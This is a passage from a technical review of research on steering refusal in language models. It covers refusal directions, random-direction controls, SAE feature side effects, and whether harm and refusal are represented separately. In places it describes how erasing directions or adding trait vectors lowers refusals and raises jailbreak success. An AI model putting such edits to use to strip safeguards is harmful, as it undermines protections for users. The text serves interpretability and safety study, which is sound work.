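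The results are compatible because the first study measured whether a random edit removes refusals, and the second measured whether it creates them. The 150 trials also used only three random seeds, so they are better evidence about those three sets of features than about random features in general.

The Qwen3 result doesn't undermine that study's main finding. The chosen feature raised refusal from 76.0 to 93.0 percent, and the size of the edit can't easily explain a rise if a random feature makes refusal collapse. But if the goal had been to lower refusal, a random feature would have seemed to work very well. Even the chosen feature nearly eliminated refusals of harmful prompts at high strengths. Some of these drops may just reflect broken text, because the scoring is based only on stock phrases and counts nonsense as a non-refusal.

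Comparing edits within the same models is more informative than comparing them between studies. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) examined how models respond when people disclose suicidal thoughts, where refusing to engage can itself be harmful. They computed a refusal direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm. As a control for each edit, they applied the same operation along a random direction.

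Goel and colleagues matched the size of one of their edits to the effect of a response protocol written by clinicians. The protocol made the models refuse fewer disclosures and lowered the activations' projection on the refusal direction. The researchers measured the average drop in projection and subtracted it in runs without the protocol. As a control, they shifted the activations by the same length in a random direction.

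| Test | Model | Unedited refusal | Refusal direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, harmless instructions | Phi-4-mini | 2% | 72% | 4% |
| Addition, harmless instructions | Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| Erasure, harmful instructions | Phi-4-mini | 95% | 12% | 94% |
| Erasure, harmful instructions | Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 2% | 89% |
| Natural-size shift, Reddit disclosures | Phi-4-mini | 19.7% | 3.7% | 21.2% |
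| Same shift at a later layer | Phi-4-mini | 19.7% | 2.2% | 7.7% |
| Natural-size shift, Reddit disclosures | Llama 3.1 8B | 18.6% | 6.2% | 7.7% |

The last three rows count only explicit refusals. In Phi-4-mini, the random shift had no clear effect at the main layer, but at a later layer it reduced refusals about two thirds as much as the refusal direction did. In Llama, it produced most of the reduction seen with the refusal direction. A broader measure also counts replies that only refer the person elsewhere or offer generic sympathy. By that measure, Llama's refusal rate fell from 34.0 to 14.9 percent with the refusal direction but only to 31.7 percent with the random one. The random shift probably turned many of Llama's explicit refusals into referrals or generic sympathy.

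Goel and colleagues also added random directions while the models were following the clinicians' protocol. Across two models, three datasets and two strengths, none of the 12 random additions raised refusal significantly, but four lowered it. All four were in Phi-4-mini, since Llama refused too rarely under the protocol for its refusal rate to fall much. On one dataset, adding the refusal direction to Phi-4-mini raised refusal from 11.5 to 65.5 percent, while adding a random direction of the same length lowered it to 2.0 percent. This is good evidence for the asymmetry, although it comes from few random directions.

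At the highest strength on the Reddit disclosures, 94.5 percent of Phi-4-mini's replies were counted as refusals, but 62.5 percent of all its replies were degenerate, meaning they repeated the same words or contained too little ordinary text. Most of the counted refusals were therefore probably broken text. Llama's refusals of one set of disclosures rose from 0.5 to 70.0 percent without any degenerate replies, so broken text can't explain that rise.

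In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested 1,000 random directions on each of three models. Without steering, the models complied with none of the harmful requests. Random steering raised compliance to between 1 and 13 percent, depending on the model and the request. In Llama 3.1 8B, random directions and benign SAE features both produced an average compliance rate of 4.6 percent. The features that most undermined refusal were nearly at right angles to a known refusal direction.

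These percentages are much smaller than the collapse in the Qwen3 study, partly because Korznikov and colleagues counted incoherent text as safe, so their figure measures how often the model gave a harmful answer, not how often it stopped refusing. Sorting replies into refusals, coherent answers and incoherent text would give both rates.

Dilution is one plausible reason for the asymmetry. If refusing requires a strong, specific signal and answering is the default, weakening everything in the residual stream will sometimes stop a refusal but rarely start one. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

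A claim that an edit lowers refusal needs a stricter control than a claim that it raises refusal. If an edit raises refusal coherently and even a few random directions fail to do so, the edit's size is unlikely to explain the effect. For an edit that lowers refusal, the experimenter should show that the replies remain coherent and that refusal drops much more than it does with many random directions, including covariance-matched ones.

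Erasing a random direction is too weak a control for erasing the refusal direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, an activation's projection on a random direction is typically about 1.6 percent of the activation's length, so erasing that direction changes very little at each layer and token. Projections on the refusal direction are probably much larger, because researchers choose it for its large difference between groups of prompts. The random-direction results of 94 and 89 percent in the table were therefore almost guaranteed. A fairer control would add a random vector at every layer and token where the refusal direction is erased, with the same length as the component removed there.

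### What a passed control leaves open

Passing a random-direction control shows that the direction of the edit matters, but not that the model uses that direction to decide whether to refuse. The direction in the first section's toy model passes easily, although it affects refusal only when $p$ rises above 20 or falls to 2, outside its natural range. A random vector of length 20 in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically move $p$ by only about 0.3, so the model would still answer a harmless request. A random vector as long as the component removed by erasure would leave $p$ near 10 on a harmful request, so the model would still refuse.

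A dose curve would show the problem, because the model refuses no harmless requests until $\kappa$ exceeds about 2.7, and it keeps refusing harmful ones until $p$ falls below the average for harmless requests. But a direction could also beat random controls at natural strengths by changing how the model understands the request, and refusal would change only as a result.

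## What else the edit changes

Counting refusals can't show whether an edit moved the model's own refusal variable or changed refusal through an off-target effect, so an experimenter has to measure more than refusal.

### Measuring selectivity

An edit is selective to the extent that it changes the intended behaviour and leaves the rest alone. If the aim is to raise refusal of harmful requests, the rest includes refusal of harmless requests, unrelated skills such as arithmetic, and the form of the reply. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call this property specificity and measure it as a set of changes:

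$$\Delta_m = m(\mathcal M') - m(\mathcal M)$$

Here $\mathcal M$ is the unedited model, $\mathcal M'$ is the steered one, and $m$ measures something that should stay the same. General measures cover fluency and unrelated abilities. Control measures cover behaviour closely related to the target, and robustness measures cover that related behaviour under unusual conditions such as jailbreaks.

Goyal and Daumé tested edits meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. The edits reduced these refusals and largely preserved general abilities, and the models still refused plainly harmful requests. But the edits made the models substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks, even when the method was designed to preserve refusal of harmful requests. None of the 12 earlier works in their survey had checked for this vulnerability.

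The edit may work by lowering a single harm score for every request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses when the score exceeds 2. Harmless requests that sound dangerous score 2.5, harmful requests inside a jailbreak score 3, and plainly harmful requests score 6. If the edit lowers every score by 1.5, the model stops refusing the first two kinds and still refuses the third. The edit then looks selective unless someone tests jailbroken requests.

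For refusal itself, the simplest measure of selectivity is the gap between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which the unedited model refuses exactly half of each kind, so the gap starts at zero. A selective edit would open a gap, but steering along any of their directions raised both rates in parallel until they approached saturation. The test is harder than ordinary use because the unedited model gets half of the prompts wrong.

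The raw gap can also change just because the model has become more cautious. Signal detection theory has a measure that allows for this:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{refusal rate, harmful}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{refusal rate, harmless})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. If harm scores have the same bell-shaped spread in both groups, and the model refuses when a score is above a threshold, then $d'$ is the distance between the groups' averages. Moving the threshold changes both refusal rates but not $d'$, so a fall in $d'$ suggests the model has become worse at telling the two groups apart.

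### A refusal feature that damages other skills

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, by O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, is an early, detailed study of these side effects. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse more harmful requests. They trained an SAE on the residual stream after the sixth layer and listed the features that were active while the model refused one typical harmful request. From these they chose the one that most consistently raised refusal on 250 test prompts. They held its activation at 10 or 12, because outputs mostly began to change only above 10.

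The refusal rates below are for WildGuard, a benchmark that includes disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. I calculated $d'$ from the published rates.

| Condition | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | $d'$ | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, unedited | 58.3% | 6.0% | 1.76 | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini, safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 1.42 | 68.0% | 83.5% |
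| Phi-3 Mini, feature at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 1.56 | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini, feature at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 1.28 | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unedited | 59.8% | 3.1% | 2.12 | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal feature at 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 2.02 | 59.1% | 60.7% |

At the higher setting, Phi-3 Mini refused almost all unsafe prompts but also more than two thirds of the safe ones. The fall in $d'$ suggests that it became both more cautious and worse at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. But the safety instruction, which involves no internal edit, also lowered $d'$, to 1.42, so some loss of discrimination doesn't show that an edit acted unnaturally. In Llama, $d'$ hardly changed, so most of the extra refusals could come from a lower threshold for refusing.

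The loss of unrelated skills is harder to explain as caution. The higher clamp roughly halved scores on both MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the safety instruction barely affected either. Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score about 25 percent, and the steered model kept only a quarter of its original margin over guessing.

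Accuracy fell in every category of MMLU, including mathematics, and the model chose option C far more often than any other. Refusals can't account for this, because O'Brien and colleagues found none in the benchmark answers. After the edit, they also added back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so its absence can't explain the damage.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the damage was specific to refusal. They used the same procedure to find a feature for Western philosophy and amplified it. The model brought up philosophy in unrelated answers and invented facts, in one case crediting Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Its benchmark accuracy could fall even further than with the refusal feature.

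If refusal features were unusually entangled with general skills, amplifying a philosophy feature should have done less damage. The comparison therefore suggests that the damage comes from the method, which holds one feature at a high constant value whatever the input. This control gives little support to the suggestion in the paper's abstract that refusal may be deeply entangled with general capabilities. However, the control tested only one feature, which came from the same refusal, so it would be useful to repeat the test with many unrelated features at matched strengths.

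O'Brien and colleagues write that their feature "mediates" refusal, but they define this to mean that intervening on the feature reliably changes behaviour, which is only control in Che and Li's sense. The benchmark results are consistent with that claim, but they make it harder to argue that the edit simply moved the model's refusal variable.

### Later work on SAE features

Steering features that weren't chosen for refusal also has side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models on ordinary encyclopedia text. Duan measured stability, which is how consistently a feature changed the model's next-token scores across contexts, and collateral spread, which is the number of later SAE features that changed noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

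A feature's stability and collateral spread were both partly predictable before any steering, from properties such as how closely other decoder directions surround the feature's own. But the best predictors differed between models. The features Duan predicted to be clean did better on both measures in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia-70M they were mainly more stable, and in Llama 3.1 8B they mainly had lower collateral spread. In Gemma 2 2B the benefit was only partial. A researcher can therefore screen features in advance, but would need to fit the screening method to each model.

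Decoder directions that lie close together also help explain why some refusal features are easy to steer. If two directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, adding $\alpha$ units of one also moves the activation by about $\alpha c$ along the other. *Look Before You Steer* reports that features in crowded neighbourhoods generally need less amplification to raise refusal, and proposes that amplifying them also amplifies neighbours that promote refusal. If so, a feature may look powerful because the edit moves several features at once. The study left other side effects for later work.

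In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a better trade-off. They built a set of 900 harmful requests embedded in plausible tasks and found that earlier SAE methods either changed too little or appeared safe only because the output collapsed. Their method suppresses features that support the harmful answer the model has begun to write, and briefly adds features active in refusals. It produced many more coherent refusals while largely preserving scores on two difficult knowledge benchmarks.

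These results show that better-designed edits can avoid much of the damage seen in Phi-3 Mini, but they are weaker evidence about how models normally refuse. Ding and colleagues steered base models and had used the larger one to develop the prompts. Without steering, that model gave harmful answers to 90.3 percent of the prompts, so there was little natural refusal for the method to explain. One version of the method also has a gate that applies the edit only to prompts it classifies as risky, so good results on harmless prompts depend partly on the gate. With an accurate gate, even a very unselective edit could look selective.

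### Vectors for other traits that change refusal

A vector made for another purpose can also change refusal as a side effect. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited vectors for traits such as self-awareness, openness and sycophancy in six chat models. They built each vector from pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differed only in the answer letter, so the method did not target refusal.

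The vectors still raised jailbreak success rates by as much as 57 points and lowered them by as much as 50. Without a jailbreak, the changes were typically below 15 points. A vector's effect on refusal is therefore weak evidence that it represents refusal.

Li and colleagues propose that the trait vectors overlap with the refusal direction. For each vector, they measured its cosine similarity to that direction and how steeply attack success changed with steering strength. Similarity explained at least 85 percent of the variation in steepness between vectors in five of the six models, but 2 percent in the smallest. The proposed overlap also fits their results on harmless requests, where a vector aligned with the refusal direction raised false refusals and one pointing away from it lowered them.

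To test the explanation causally, the researchers projected the refusal direction out of each trait vector $v$ before adding it. If the overlap caused the whole effect, adding the corrected vector should barely change jailbreak success. Instead, the average size of the change fell by only about 11 to 25 percent, depending on the model. Where the original changes were small, random variation could hide some of the benefit of removing the overlap. But even where the original changes averaged more than 12 points, removing the overlap eliminated only 16 to 20 percent of the change.

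The strong correlation is compatible with this weak result because it measures how well overlap predicts differences between vectors, not how much of each vector's effect comes from the overlap. Suppose a vector's effect on refusal is $0.2a + 0.8b$, where $a$ is its component along the known refusal direction and $b$ is its component along another direction that affects refusal. If $a$ and $b$ are always equal, $a$ predicts the effect perfectly, but removing $a$ eliminates only a fifth of the effect. Li and colleagues suggest that other such directions exist, or that later layers recreate the component they removed.

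Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore learned which direction to remove. They optimised for a direction whose removal would restore the model's refusals of harmful requests, keep the trait effect, and add no refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests for three traits and seven scenarios, six of which used jailbreaks.

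| Model | Unsteered | Trait vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the known refusal direction undid 13, 45 and 15 percent of the rise in the three models. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of it in Llama and more than all of it in the Qwen models. On average, the corrected vectors had 88 to 113 percent of the original effect on the trait. The effect on safety is largely avoidable, and Li and Kasneci take this to mean that the trait vector contains a separable component that degrades safety.

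The geometry allows another reading, because removing a direction can also add something. Let $\hat v$ be the trait vector scaled to length one, and let $u$ be a refusal direction at a right angle to it. If the optimisation removes the direction $\cos\theta\,\hat v - \sin\theta\,u$, the remaining vector is

$$v^* = \lVert v\rVert\,(\sin^2\theta\;\hat v + \sin\theta\cos\theta\;u)$$

With $\sin^2\theta = 0.9$, the new vector keeps 90 percent of the trait component and gains a component towards refusal 0.3 times as long as the original vector. The original vector had no refusal component to remove, so the edit's effect would come from the one it added.

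This can't fully explain the Qwen results, where the corrected vectors lowered attack success on average whether Li and Kasneci added or subtracted them. If the vectors only pushed the model towards refusal, subtracting them should have raised attack success. Perhaps they also disrupt the jailbreaks themselves. In any case, the learned direction is a useful correction, but its success doesn't show that the model uses it to compute refusal.

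### Openings, wording and actual refusals

An edit may also change the form of a reply without changing whether the model refuses. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (November 2026), Kazei tried to turn wrong answers into admissions of ignorance by pushing Qwen3-1.7B's activation at the last prompt token along a direction that separates refusals from wrong answers. The model's natural refusals nearly always begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei measured how often a reply began with a typical first word of a refusal, and had a language model judge the complete reply.

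| Questions, 30 in each group | Measure | Unedited | Push of 0.9 times the activation's length | Push of 1.8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originally answered wrongly | Refusal opening | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| Originally answered wrongly | Judged a refusal | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Originally answered correctly | Refusal opening | 0% | 63% | 100% |
| Originally answered correctly | Judged correct | 100% | 57% | 53% |

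When every reply opened like a refusal, about half of the replies to the second group still contained the right answer. "As of" can introduce either a refusal or a fact. Forcing the opening words worked about as well as the edit, so most of the edit's effect seems to come from its choice of the first word. However, 30 questions are too few to show that the two rates of actual refusal are equal.

Claims about mechanism depend heavily on the choice of outcome. Questions that the model naturally refused had an opening rate and a judged refusal rate of 100 percent. The push covered the entire difference between the two kinds of question when measured by openings, but only 30 percent when measured by complete replies. These fractions resemble installation scores, although the push was not a natural value. The experiment concerned missing knowledge, so the proportions may differ for safety refusals.

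Scoring by stock phrases, as in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, has a similar weakness. It counts a reply that apologises and then answers as a refusal, and it misses refusals in unusual words. The keyword classifier in *Look Before You Steer* detected only 57.5 percent of actual refusals. Suppose a model refuses 60 percent of requests both before and after an edit, but the edit makes its refusals more formulaic, so the classifier detects 90 percent of them instead of 57.5 percent. The measured refusal rate would rise from 34.5 to 54 percent.

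Khindkar and Povarova showed such a change of wording in Gemma 2 9B. They used questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt, which it already declined with phrases like "as a large language model". When they added the average difference between harmful and neutral prompts, the model still declined more than 80 percent of the time, but its refusals now mentioned harm and illegality.

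Terms from the paper's list of content-safety language rose from 2.55 to 7.11 per 100 tokens when the added vector was as long as the natural difference, and to 10.37 when it was twice as long. Random directions of matched size gave 1.13 to 2.16 at the strengths tested. The effect was therefore specific to the direction and already present at a natural size. The test used only ten prompts. The list also included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals rather than more talk of harm.

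The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect. Adding the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests raised the frequency of phrases like "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. The harmful direction thus seems to carry more information about how to word a refusal than the other direction does.

Another experiment by Khindkar and Povarova shows how easily a change in the form of refusal can be mistaken for a loss of refusal. They switched off a group of SAE features associated with questions about the model. According to a phrase-based classifier, refusals of those questions fell from 100 to 35 percent. According to a language-model judge, formal refusals fell from 65 to 40 percent, but softer deflections rose from 35 to 50 percent, and only 10 percent of the replies were neither. When they switched off features associated with harmful requests, formal refusals of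 those requests fell from 100 to 70 percent and deflections rose only to 5 percent, so that edit changed more than the wording.

### Side effects and mechanism transfer

A side effect weakens the case for mechanism transfer when it could have caused the change in refusal. A small change in tone probably couldn't have caused it, but the damage to Phi-3 Mini's skills might have. A model that has lost most of its advantage over guessing on MMLU may also misunderstand safe requests and refuse them for that reason. Counting refusals with the philosophy feature amplified would help test this. If amplifying it did as much damage without raising refusal, general damage would be a poor explanation for the refusals.

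Side effects don't refute mechanism transfer, because the model may use the same variable for several purposes. A variable for recognised harm could influence whether the model refuses, which reasons it gives and whether it adds a warning. Moving that variable should change all three, and an edit that changed only refusal would reproduce only part of what the variable normally does. This may be why Khindkar and Povarova's harmful direction changed the wording of refusals as well.

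One way to tell the two cases apart is to look at how the model behaves without the edit. If harmful requests ordinarily produce more warnings than matched harmless ones, giving a harmless request the harmful value should also produce extra warnings. Losing the ability to do arithmetic is less likely to be part of the variable's normal role, but an experimenter can check by setting the feature to its typical harmful value while the model solves math problems. If the model refuses more harmless requests at that value but still does arithmetic as well as before, the damage at higher values probably comes from the size of the edit.

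The strength of the clamp seems to matter in Phi-3 Mini. Raising it from 10 to 12 increased refusal of unsafe prompts by only 5 points, but increased refusal of safe prompts by 28 points and lowered the MMLU score by 23. Refusal of unsafe prompts rose less partly because it was already above 90 percent. Without the feature's unclamped values, we also can't tell whether even 10 is within its normal range.

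High selectivity doesn't prove mechanism transfer either, because editing a late feature that only represents the upcoming words "I'm sorry" could change refusals without changing any benchmark score.

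## Which internal variable the edit changes

An edit that makes a model refuse more often may change the decision to refuse, an earlier judgement that the request is harmful, or something that merely correlates with both. The small causal model from earlier has separate variables for recognised harm ($H$) and the decision ($D$), but the two nearly always agree on ordinary requests. So if a direction is computed from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, we can't tell which of the two it represents.

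Requests on which the two disagree make it possible to split the usual contrast. Write $\mu$ for the average activation of a group of requests. Then

$$\mu_{\text{harmful, refused}} - \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}} = \underbrace{(\mu_{\text{harmful, refused}} - \mu_{\text{harmful, answered}})}_{\text{refusal differs}} + \underbrace{(\mu_{\text{harmful, answered}} - \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}})}_{\text{harmfulness differs}}$$

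Joad and colleagues measured several such contrasts in Gemma 2 9B. The direction of the whole difference had a cosine of only about 0.47 with the direction of the part in which refusal differs. The direction between refused and answered harmless requests was nearly perpendicular to the usual one, with an average cosine of 0.10. Sampling noise can't explain this, since estimates from separate halves of the data had cosines with each other of 0.92 for the usual contrast and 0.77 for the harmless one. Much of the usual direction in this model therefore seems to reflect something other than refusal itself. The split doesn't isolate refusal perfectly, because the harmful requests that a model answers are probably less blatant than the ones it refuses.

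### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such disagreements to find where a model represents each variable. They had found that models refused harmful instructions less often without the control tokens that a chat format adds after the instruction. This suggested that refusal partly forms at those tokens, so they compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

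At each position, harmful instructions that the model refused formed one cluster, and harmless instructions that it answered formed another. The informative cases were the harmful instructions it answered and the harmless ones it refused.

| Instruction | Nearer cluster at the end of the instruction | Nearer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
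| Harmless, but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the instruction grouped by harmfulness, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. They used the difference in activations between harmful and harmless instructions at the earlier position as a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions, so you can't tell the two apart by counting refusals.

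Joad and colleagues' results don't fit this picture well, even though they also measured activations at a control token after the instruction. With a cosine of 0.10, refused harmless requests could be nearer to the refused harmful average than to the answered harmless average only if they were more than five times as far from the answered harmless average as the refused harmful requests are. The two groups used different models and prompts, so the end of the prompt may represent refusal more purely in some models than in others.

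Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the activations at the end of the instruction still resembled those of harmful requests. In Qwen2, a detector based on this resemblance correctly classified 75 percent of jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The information about harm therefore often remains in the activations during a jailbreak, but a detector's success doesn't show whether the model itself uses that information.

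### Asking the steered model about harm

If an edit changes the model's judgement of harm, the model should answer questions about harm differently. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a "reply inversion task". They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. The correct answer for a harmful request is therefore a word that normally begins a compliant answer, and for a harmless request it is a word that normally expresses refusal.

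Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with these cases:

| Request | Edit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Harmfulness direction added | Certainly |
| Harmless | Refusal direction added | No |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Harmfulness direction subtracted | No |
| Harmful | Refusal direction added | No |

The results for the harmfulness direction are more informative than those for the refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction produced "Certainly", so it can't simply promote the wording of refusals. Adding the refusal direction produced "No" for both kinds of request, even where "No" was the wrong answer. We would expect this if the refusal direction left the judgement of harm unchanged, but also if it promoted "No" so strongly that the judgement no longer affected the answer.

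A reader raised a similar worry in the comments on a blog post about the work, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. The researchers confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this test is the rate of "No" answers, and suggested that the refusal direction may act shallowly by eliciting refusal tokens. Using neutral labels such as "A" and "B", and swapping their meanings on half of the trials, would avoid the problem.

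*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), a study of models that reason in writing before they answer, asked for a safety classification without forcing a choice between those two words. Steering a model against its harmfulness direction made it classify harmful requests as safe. Steering it against a compliance direction made it refuse the classification task itself, replying that it could not assist. This is better evidence that the two directions do different things, because a bias towards the word "No" can't explain the results.

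A later replication gave mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, added a harm direction during the inversion task and reversed 33 percent of the replies of Qwen2.5 14B and 23 percent of those of Llama 3.1 8B. In a stricter test that matched the length of the edit to that of random directions, the harm direction reversed none of Llama's replies and pushed them towards "safe". The original Llama effect may have come from the size of the edit rather than its direction. Zhao and colleagues used other Llama models, so this doesn't refute their results, but the harmfulness direction doesn't work equally well in every model.

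Harm recognition and refusal may also develop at different stages of training. In OLMo-3 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, Reblitz-Richardson compared the base model's harmful–harmless direction with the fine-tuned model's refusal direction. Their cosine similarity was 0.155, about twice the 95th percentile for comparable random directions but far from a match. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory report, steering the fine-tuned model with harmfulness directions from late in the first round of training had modest effects, and directions from later training stages had much larger ones. Both results fit the possibility, raised earlier by Arditi and colleagues' findings in base models, that fine-tuning connects an existing representation of harm to refusal. That link may also be adjustable, since *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that couples the two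 directions more tightly to make models safer.

### Several directions that control refusal

Even if harm and refusal are separate variables, neither has to correspond to just one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of comparing average activations. They searched for vectors that raise refusal when added and lower it when erased, while erasing them leaves replies to harmless requests nearly unchanged. They then looked for entire cones of such vectors. A cone contains every combination

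$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N,\qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $N$ perpendicular unit vectors $b_i$, except zero. In every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found refusal cones with up to five dimensions. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, but larger Qwen models could support larger cones than smaller ones.

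A cone of directions that raise refusal doesn't imply several refusal variables. Suppose that later layers respond only to the projection on a single direction $w$, and that each $b_i$ has a component of $1/\sqrt N$ along $w$. A unit vector in the cone then has the component

$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_N}{\sqrt N} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sqrt N}$$

along $w$, because non-negative numbers whose squares add up to 1 have a sum of at least 1. In a five-dimensional cone, every direction therefore has at least 45 percent of its length along $w$, and adding any of them would raise refusal.

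The erasure results are harder to explain this way. If the activation has a component $p$ along $w$ and nothing else within the span of the cone, erasing one $b_i$ lowers that component only to $p(1 - 1/N)$. For $N = 5$, this is a 20 percent reduction, which would stop few refusals unless the model was already close to answering. So the cones are some evidence against a single direction, mainly because of the erasure results.

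Perpendicular directions may still not be independent, since a later layer can turn a change along one into a change along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in both directions. They found a refusal vector perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector, and erasing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore propose a stricter condition, called representational independence. Let $h_\ell$ be the unedited activation at layer $\ell$, and let $h_\ell^{-b}$ be the activation there when the experimenter erases $b$ throughout the network. Two directions $a$ and $b$ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at each of them,

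$$\cos(h_\ell,\, a) = \cos(h_\ell^{-b},\, a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \cos(h_\ell,\, b) = \cos(h_\ell^{-a},\, b)$$

This means that erasing one direction doesn't change how strongly the activations express the other.

Wollschläger and colleagues enforced this condition approximately, at the last token of harmful instructions, and still found several directions that affected refusal more than random vectors did. Each additional direction was less effective. Erasing several together affected refusal more than erasing one, but combining difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no improvement. They conclude that refusal has multiple independent mechanisms.

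The results don't quite establish that the directions are separate mechanisms. Suppose a model refuses when $p_a + p_b$ exceeds a threshold, where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the projections of its activations on two directions that don't affect each other. The directions are representationally independent, and erasing both has a larger effect than erasing one, but the model makes a single decision based on the sum. The two projections could be two sources of evidence about harm. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they optimised all their directions towards the same target responses, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

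It is also unclear how much the model uses these directions when no one edits it. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that specially optimised text can weaken one of them, so input tokens alone can affect it. But they optimised the text both to weaken the direction and to obtain a compliant answer, so the weaker direction may not have caused the compliance. Ordinary requests may also hardly change the direction at all.

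### Refusals for different reasons

A model can refuse because a request is dangerous, because it lacks the information, or because it can't make sense of the question. Joad and colleagues derived eleven directions from contrasts of this kind. The differences between categories are real, since directions for the same category, computed from different small samples of prompts, typically had a cosine of at least 0.95, while the main safety direction had a cosine of only 0.13 with the one for incomplete requests. Some categories were much closer, such as hate speech and help with crimes, whose directions had a cosine of 0.92.

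Strong steering along any of the eleven directions made Gemma refuse at least 88 percent of both harmful and harmless requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, ten of the directions produced refusal rates of at least 85 percent, but the one for incomplete requests produced rates of only 65 and 70 percent. The refusals also differed in wording. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced statements that it is not a person and has no feelings or thoughts. Steering along the one for incomplete requests produced expressions of confusion, even when the request was clear. Such a vector may change whether the model treats a request as unclear, rather than whether it treats it as something it should not help with, and a classifier would count the response as a refusal in either case.

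Erasure revealed clearer differences than strong addition. On the same test set, where the unedited models refuse half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones, erasing Gemma's direction for help with crimes eliminated all refusals. Erasing its direction for incomplete requests eliminated refusals of harmless requests, but Gemma still refused 34 percent of the harmful ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, erasing the crime direction left refusal rates of 42 and 40 percent, while erasing the incomplete-request direction left 46 and 16 percent. These differences may be smaller on ordinary prompts, because this test set deliberately includes borderline mistakes, and even unrelated edits could correct some of them.

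Joad and colleagues attribute the similar steering effects to a core of shared features. For each category, they listed the 1,000 SAE features whose activity best separated refused harmful-type requests from answered benign ones. In Gemma, between 421 and 591 features appeared in all eleven lists, depending on the layer. The overlap may partly reflect the prompts, because ten of the eleven categories drew their benign requests from the same dataset. A feature that is unusually inactive on that dataset would appear on most of the lists even if it were unrelated to refusal.

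Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, reduced this problem by matching the prompts more closely. They built 213 sets of four requests that share a topic and form. One request in each set asks about something fictional or otherwise unknowable, another asks for something unsafe or private, and each has a slightly altered version that the model should answer. They used three chat models and a version of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal, and kept only sets on which all six refused and answered as intended.

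Subtracting the answerable version from the refused one gives a knowledge-refusal direction and a safety-refusal direction. At the layer where they were most similar, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79. Son and colleagues also split each direction into a part along their common axis and a remainder, and found lengths of 0.92 to 0.95 for the common part and 0.32 to 0.39 for the remainder. This adds no new evidence, because the lengths follow from the cosine $c$:

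$$\text{common part} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}},\qquad \text{remainder} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

Even two perpendicular directions would each have a common part of 0.71.

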